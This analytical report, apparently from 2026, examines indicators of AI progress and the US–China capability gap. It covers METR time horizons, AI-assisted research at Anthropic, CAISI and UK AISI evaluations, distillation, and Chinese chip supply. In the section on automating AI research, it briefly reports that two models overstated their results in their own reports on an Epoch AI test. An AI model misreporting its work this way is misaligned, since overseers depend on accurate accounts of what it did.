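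The time horizon is also becoming less useful as a measure. To find the point where a model starts to fail, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's range for its horizon therefore ran from 5 hours to 66, wide enough to be consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion. If the true figure was 12 hours, the horizon had doubled every three months since GPT-5. But 5 hours would mean one doubling in about eight months, slower than METR's original trend, and 66 hours would mean one every six weeks. METR has since reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that capabilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

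Critics also question what the horizon means. Marcus points out that succeeding half the time is a low bar, and that METR's tasks could still separate the best models if it required 80% or 95% success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR used a small and biased sample of people. He adds that a computer can score every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none requires interacting with other people. These objections make a 16-hour horizon a poor guide to what AI could do in an office, but they matter less for spotting a change of pace, provided that METR keeps measuring the same way.

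Data from inside the companies support the critics. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR-style estimates with records of how researchers at OpenAI and Google use AI. Agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert can be up to ten times faster.

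Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. But OpenAI's November research update, *Research acceleration* (2026), shows that the agents' success rate on longer tasks, those of two to four hours, doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

A doubling time that rose above seven months and stayed there for a year would be evidence of a plateau, but only if METR had enough hard tasks to measure it. The 80% horizon is currently more useful because models reach the limits of the test later on that measure.

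### AI's share of AI research

AI that can do AI research might speed up its own development. This is the main route to the repeated self-improvement in Sullivan and Feldman's definition of superintelligence. Companies measure this effect by how much work AI agents do, how much faster people work with them, and whether models improve sooner as a result.

Measures of activity are rising quickly. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Its research staff now log 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June the agents were still doing less work than the people. But the agents rarely did high-level planning,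 and a day of their work may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's time.

Staff give impressive but doubtful estimates of how much AI helps them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR, during its 11-week investigation of the company's research, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic cited in an earlier risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging AI's effect on their work.

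METR's better evidence is how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Since October 2025, scores on the company's index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration and thinks that AI assistance explains most of it. The acceleration is clear only when the analysis includes unreleased models.

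Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

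The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-off boost a year later. If so, its pace should now stay at the new rate, rather than keep rising as it should if AI were increasingly driving its own development.

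AI has performed much less impressively in direct tests of its ability to do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

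In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

METR ran a similar test using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two gained only about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle but that many weren't very original.

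These failures are compatible with a faster pace at Anthropic. People there still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, so AI can save them a lot of time on code and experiments without having the best ideas. The tests also used models weaker than Anthropic's internal ones. But assistance alone can speed up research only so far. If people still have to choose every direction and computing power limits the number of experiments, progress might barely speed up even if agents do ten times as much work.

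The clearest sign of a plateau in this area would be agents doing more of the work every quarter while models improved no faster. For superintelligence, the most important sign would be an AI system that matched or beat a new human method it had never seen, then did so again on a different problem.

### What forecasts add

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the contributors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The contributors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

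Forecasters learn about AI from the same evidence as everyone else. The project changed its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so analysts who have already counted METR's work on Anthropic should give the new forecast little extra weight. Forecasts can still help analysts find arguments they have missed and see how far experts disagree. In February 2026, a METR researcher used a simple model to estimate that AI research would be 99% automated by around 2032.

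Forecasters have erred in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached about three hours that month, and he lengthened his timelines. Six months later, METR's central estimate passed eight hours. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team was also surprised by what it found at Anthropic.

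*AI 2027* looks right or wrong depending on the measure. Mowshowitz thinks the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

### Which signals lead and which confirm

Construction and chip orders give the longest warning, often a year or more. Pretraining loss gives the next longest, because a developer knows it as soon as a base model is ready, before reinforcement learning, testing and release. A government with access to this figure could learn of an unusually strong model months before the public did. However, pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

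Tests of how well a model does AI research can signal further acceleration, because a model's research ability affects how soon its successors arrive. A surprisingly strong result on these tests makes acceleration more likely, so it should raise an agency's estimate of the odds of superintelligence more than an equally surprising score in chemistry or law.

Benchmark scores and time horizons mostly confirm a change that has already taken place inside a company. They are still essential, because they can show that a fall in loss has produced useful abilities or that a pause in training compute hasn't stopped progress. Revenue and performance in real jobs take even longer to change. An agency that waited for them would be more certain, but it might have little time left to act.

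Early signals suggest that AI progress is speeding up, though catch-up could explain much of this. The next few base models from OpenAI and Anthropic should help show whether it does. Analysts could write down now that another year in which loss falls by more than 0.1 would be evidence against a one-off catch-up at OpenAI, and that a return to yearly falls of about 0.02 would be evidence for it.

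A deliberate slowdown could make that test misleading. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels of loss that they won't go below until they can better understand and monitor their models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. If companies followed either proposal, loss would stop falling and new models would arrive less often, as they would if the technology had reached its limits. Analysts would need to know why a developer had stopped, since a company that chose to pause could start again at any time.

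## How fast are rivals catching up, and why do the estimates disagree?

In February 2024, more than a dozen engineers and industry insiders thought China was at least a year behind the United States in generative AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. One investor put the gap at two to three years. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones, and claimed to have trained it for just $6 million. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the biggest such loss in US stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across all American technology stocks at $1 trillion.

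On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Many people nevertheless decided that China had caught up.

The $6 million figure was also less surprising than it looked. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a fifth of what GPT-4 took. But GPT-4 was 22 months old when R1 came out. If better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance threefold a year, any developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than a seventh of the computing power. R1 scored well above GPT-4, so DeepSeek's engineers had done impressive work, but much of the saving was available to other developers too.

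People have argued about the size of the gap ever since. Estimates published in 2026 run from about one month to nine.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The usual way to calculate a capability lag is to count the months between the release of a Chinese model and that of the first American model to score as high. The result depends heavily on what goes into the score.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. The comparison used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

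CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A model has a 50% chance if its capability equals the task's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its capability is higher by 1. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving each field equal weight.

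In this model, the odds that an AI system solves a task are e raised to the power θ − δ, where θ is the system's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two systems attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their capabilities. CAISI reports capability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times those of V4 Pro. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the ratio at roughly 10 to 16.

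The same odds ratio produces a large difference in success rates on hard tasks and a small one on easy tasks. On a task that V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 58% chance, but on one that V4 Pro has a 90% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance. Tests that are easy for both models therefore hide most of the gap in capability.

To turn points into months, CAISI fitted trend lines to the best models from each country, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The American line ran about eight months ahead. But the formula treats ability as a single quantity, so an estimate in months can't show that V4 Pro trailed much further on some tasks than on others. It solved 97% of one set of contest mathematics problems, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, but only about 32% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71%.

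### What other testers found

DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months, a figure quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The paper's benchmark results imply a smaller gap. According to CAISI, those results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

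Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones on cyber abilities only. Both open-weight models it tested were Chinese, so its results also measure a Chinese lag. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reported that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. The other model, V4 Pro, matched a closed model from five months earlier.

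UK AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. UK AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. V4 Pro did worse than that range suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for cyberattacks even at release.

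CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives similar figures. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and about as well in cyber as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

CAISI changed its mix of tests between its two reports, which may explain some of the two months China appears to have gained on the United States between April and June. The July set left out abstract reasoning, in which V4 Pro had scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5, and added a benchmark on exploiting software flaws.

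A month after GLM-5.2, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which immediately ranked third on an index of AI models kept by the company Artificial Analysis. K3 did much worse in a joint British and American test the following week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the strongest models.

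The testers also tested whether K3 could exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target. K3 managed none, but it scored 32% on the benchmark as a whole because it made progress on the earlier steps. K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it is based on that benchmark alone.

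By September, K3 had slipped to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as new American models came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The most recent estimates still disagree. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record-low performance gap of around 3%. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put the lag at six to seven months.

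### How one model can be two months behind or eight

Many people measured V4 Pro within a few weeks of its release, and their results show how much the estimated lag depends on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the lowest independent estimate. It uses the Artificial Analysis index and looks up the first closed model that scored at least as high as V4 Pro.

| Source of the estimate | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Basis |
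|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's benchmark results, as CAISI reads them | About 2 months | Tests that DeepSeek chose |
| yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | First closed model to match it on the Artificial Analysis index |
| DeepSeek's written estimate | 3–6 months | The company's own judgement |
| UK AISI, short tasks | 5 months | Closest closed model on 70 cyber tasks |
| UK AISI, network attack | More than 7 months | Fell short of a model 7 months older |
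| CAISI | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks in five fields |

Much of the disagreement depends on whether developers could see the tests in advance. CAISI used two tests that developers could not fully see: a semi-private set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on both, but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test. Estimates for GLM-5.2 differed in a similar way. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

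Developers have good reasons to prepare for public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes a direct link between rankings on the Artificial Analysis index and share prices, and notes that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. Because the practice is common across the industry, it narrows the measured gap only if Chinese developers do more of it than American ones. The secrecy of some tests also can't explain everything, since V4 Pro was furthest behind on hacking challenges that anyone can download.

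That is why it matters which subjects the benchmarks cover. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, none tested cyber abilities, and hardly any tested serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

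Analysts also have to decide how to measure the lag when no American model has the same score as the Chinese one. On Epoch AI's index, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5's 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 that November. The lag is five months if analysts count from Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to score higher, and eight if they count from GPT-5. If they assume that American scores rose steadily between the two, it is about seven.

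This may explain why two of Epoch AI's figures for the gap seem inconsistent. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026, up from the three months they found in October 2025. Yet Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points on its index, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart.

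A fitted trend line avoids this problem but can miss a sudden change. For K3, scaling01 calculated the lag both ways on two indexes.

| Index | Nearest American models | Fitted trend |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Changing the index moves the estimate by at least three months, compared with less than two for changing the method. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short coding problems, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each benchmark is, which makes it the better guide to general ability.

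Gaps in percentage points mislead in a different way. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Because scores bunch near the top of a test, a rival that stays one year behind could trail by 23 points when the leader scores 73% and by only 3 when the leader reaches 98%. The gap can therefore fall to a record low without the rival catching up.

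All these figures use model release dates. American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. To account for this difference, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lag, but that is a personal estimate, and outsiders have little evidence to check it against.

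Planners often need to know how long a rival will take to match a new American ability. This requires a forecast, which can differ a lot from the lag measured in the past. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a likely range of about nine to 14 months. The forecast is longer than the measured lag because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. UK AISI likewise warns that its lag estimate of four to seven months can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in cyber.

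These choices could decide whether a trigger goes off. If the threshold for reopening the decision on chip controls were six months, GLM-5.2 would have been just above it in June 2026 on CAISI's overall measure and well below it on CAISI's cyber measure. The agreement would have to name the tests, the subject and the method of calculation, or each side could pick the figure that suited it.

### Is CAISI's yardstick fair?

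CAISI's charts for V4 Pro show China falling further behind over time. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap, and raises the possibility of a political motive. The suspicion is understandable, and CAISI has to work harder to be believed, because the Commerce Secretary, who oversees it, wants a particular result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that it proved "American AI dominates".

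CAISI responds that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark, to rule out that it had set the model up badly. For GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai supplied. Without that prompt, the scores would have been 5–10% lower.

Choosing the tests in advance rules out one kind of bias, but CAISI could still have picked tests on which American models do well. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, which accounts for some of the largest gaps. CAISI also switched off some safeguards on the American models in its GLM-5.2 tests, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but ordinary customers would see a smaller difference.

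The results since May make a deliberate slant less likely. CAISI next reported a smaller lag, which a politically motivated agency would have had reason to avoid, and UK AISI found almost the same cyber gap with its own tests. An agency that wants one official series should probably keep CAISI's held-out tests, publish the results with and without each subject, and avoid changing the mix between reports.

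### How much of the catching up is copying?

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed the American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

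The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. Their strongest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, is that these campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The amount of data a company took doesn't establish this. Asking an American model questions is cheap compared with training, so a developer might do it millions of times even if it helped only a little.

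The dispute is partly between people with something to gain, since an American official has reason to blame copying of US models and people close to Chinese companies have reason to play it down. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, quotes a US official who says Washington believes distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

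Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had become mainstream. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. But much of this work aimed to make small, cheap models for industry, so it shows that Chinese engineers know how to distil but much less about how their best models became so good.

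The think tank IFP has tried to quantify the effect. According to ChinaTalk, leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how performance has risen with computing power in the past, IFP expects this advantage to give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months, which would leave a lag close to the one Epoch AI observes.

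The match is less reassuring than it looks because IFP had little evidence for its estimate of distillation's effect, and relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with R1. The number of months China has made up also depends on which estimate of its lag is right. It is five if China is eight months behind, as CAISI found in April, and ten if it is three months behind, as the Artificial Analysis index suggests. People who disagree about the gap will therefore disagree about its causes even if they accept IFP's starting figure.

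ChinaTalk argues that following American companies closely helps Chinese laboratories in many ways besides distillation. They can buy the training tasks and datasets that American companies used a few months earlier, often for much less. They can also copy methods that others have already shown to work, and may pick up secrets from spies or gossip. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow at all.

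ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese engineers are simply better at using scarce chips, because laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and should find more improvements. But a laboratory can narrow the gap without discovering improvements faster than its rivals if it adopts theirs quickly and keeps a few of its own. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who strongly supports export controls, credits DeepSeek with real engineering achievements in V4, including a much more efficient way of handling very long texts.

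scaling01 found that the leading Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since sometime between August and October 2025. This timing doesn't settle the matter either, because the faster improvement could reflect large-scale distillation, the fact that following is easier than leading, or the decision to look only at the Chinese laboratories that were improving fastest.

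### Why the cause matters for export controls

Chip controls do different things depending on how Chinese developers keep up.

| Main reason for keeping up | Effect of chip controls | More direct response |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Still limit training on American answers and the number of customers a company can serve | Detect fake accounts and hide models' reasoning |
| Smuggled or rented American chips | Could do more if officials closed the gaps | Enforce the rules and restrict remote access |
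| Better methods | Still slow China down, but by less than a count of chips suggests | Few, since good ideas spread |
| Chinese-made chips | Lose much of their force | Restrict chipmaking equipment |

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the output of one expensive query can be reused many times. But developers who distil still need chips. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the hardware to offer V4 Pro to most customers, and US officials say it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

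McGuire concludes from V4 that the controls are working and that closing the loopholes could give the United States a lead of years. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and has accused several of distilling its models, thinks that stopping both distillation and evasion of the chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP's figures support the lower end of that range. On those figures, the present advantage in computing power would give the United States a lead of about 13 months if distillation stopped, and a longer lead would also require cutting off more chips.

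If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, they will find it hard to overtake those models. If an American company held back a new model for six months of safety testing, its Chinese rivals would have to wait six months to learn from the model's answers, so ChinaTalk expects the gap to stay much the same or even grow. But if Chinese developers are keeping up through their own methods and chips, the same delay would help them catch up.

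Recent policy changes should provide some evidence. American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning and block suspicious users. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to below 1%. But the United States restricted remote access to chips at around the same time, in November 2026, so a wider gap in 2027 would not by itself show whether the companies' measures or the chip restrictions had worked.

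Comparing subjects might help to separate the effect of the new defences from that of a chip shortage. Hiding a model's reasoning protects mathematics better than coding, because a customer who uses a coding agent can still see every file it edits and every test it runs. If the new defences are the main obstacle, Chinese models should fall further behind in mathematics first. A chip shortage should slow them in every subject. If the lag stays at six or seven months in every subject, either Chinese developers depend on American models and chips less than Washington believes, or they have found ways around both sets of restrictions.

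## How can outsiders tell whether China is racing for the frontier?

A country can trail in AI because it can't do better or because it has other priorities, and American policymakers need to know which is true of China. If Beijing is racing but lacks chips, selling it chips would speed up its development of frontier models. If it cares more about spreading AI through the economy, the same chips might mostly run chatbots and factory software.

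Most of the evidence that outsiders can collect concerns China's capability. If its biggest AI data centre turned out to be small by American standards, the reason could be export controls or a lack of interest in racing. Analysts would learn almost nothing about intent from this finding, because it is about equally likely whether or not China is racing. They can learn more from the choices Chinese companies and officials make, such as how they use the chips they have and which chips they turn down.

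### Horinger from above

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, runs a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where electricity is cheap and plentiful. The Epoch AI study *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. After a broad search, Epoch AI found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

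Cottier and Bye started with the cooling units on the roofs. Chips turn the power they use into heat, so the type, size and number of these units indicate how much computing equipment a building can support. Satellite images showed nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. Those in the northern zone had so few cooling towers that they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of equipment. Epoch AI checked this estimate against the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts), according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

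The next step was to find out which buildings were running. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed the coloured "ghosts" that appear when fan blades are moving. Three of the four buildings were in use, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start by December.

Satellite images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred the chip counts from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare these with American chips, they converted them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 is estimated to have about 14 times the central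 figure. If that estimate is right, the confidence interval puts Horinger at between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

The images reveal less about motive. In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, one building is structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but not operational until May 2026. Huawei may have been waiting for chips or may not have been in a hurry.

Sales figures are better evidence. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger had used only about 11% of them by August. All the chips sold would together come to nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents, about 60% of Colossus 2. A chip shortage explains China's low total but not why the chips are so spread out. Huawei has many customers, and Beijing apparently hasn't made them pool their purchases. That is modest evidence against a state-led race, though linking so many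 chips into one system would also be difficult.

China looks much closer to the United States when data centres are measured by electricity rather than computing capacity. According to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), SemiAnalysis puts operating capacity at 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, a US lead of 2.3 to 1, with about 50 more gigawatts under construction or announced in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs and production records, puts 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, a lead of about 7 to 1. One reason for the difference is that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as Huawei's.

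China's boom in data-centre construction shows that someone expects to use a great deal of computing power. Chinese builders usually finish a data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* concludes that China can put up a one-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. This gap fits a country racing for the frontier without enough chips, but a country preparing for mass adoption of AI would need the buildings too.

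### Chips that China makes, smuggles and rents

The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI therefore estimated Huawei's output by adding up its possible sources of memory: Chinese factories, foreign stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing capacity, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. With only Chinese-made memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

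Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, while the older 910C does about three-quarters as much. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's processors smaller because too many large ones made by SMIC would be defective. Huawei would be unlikely to choose this design freely, so it is good evidence that the company is short of manufacturing capacity.

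Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company couldn't meet demand for its AI chips in China and so had no plan for full-scale expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. But the unmet demand could come from companies that want to use AI as well as from those that want to train it.

A single failure to enforce export controls can throw off estimates of China's chip supply. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million processors for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Those processors gave China computing power equivalent to about a million H100s, more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

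Smuggling is even harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations into chips that left legal supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their typical sales. The first gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the second gives 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but the combined range is wide, mainly because investigators may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the smuggling.

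Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rentals provide about a fifth of China's computing power, and a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. The estimates rely partly on guesses about which foreign data centres have Chinese tenants. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of China's total computing power at more than a third.

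| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | How uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | Depends on memory that Huawei may have stockpiled or smuggled |
| Chips smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips rented abroad, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | ChinaTalk calls its figures "illustrative, not gospel" |
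| All computing available to China in 2026 | 4.6 million | ChinaTalk's figures imply about 6 million |

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* attributes the estimate of 4.6 million to IFP. IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% from American-designed chips, but it made that forecast before the United States restricted remote access in November.

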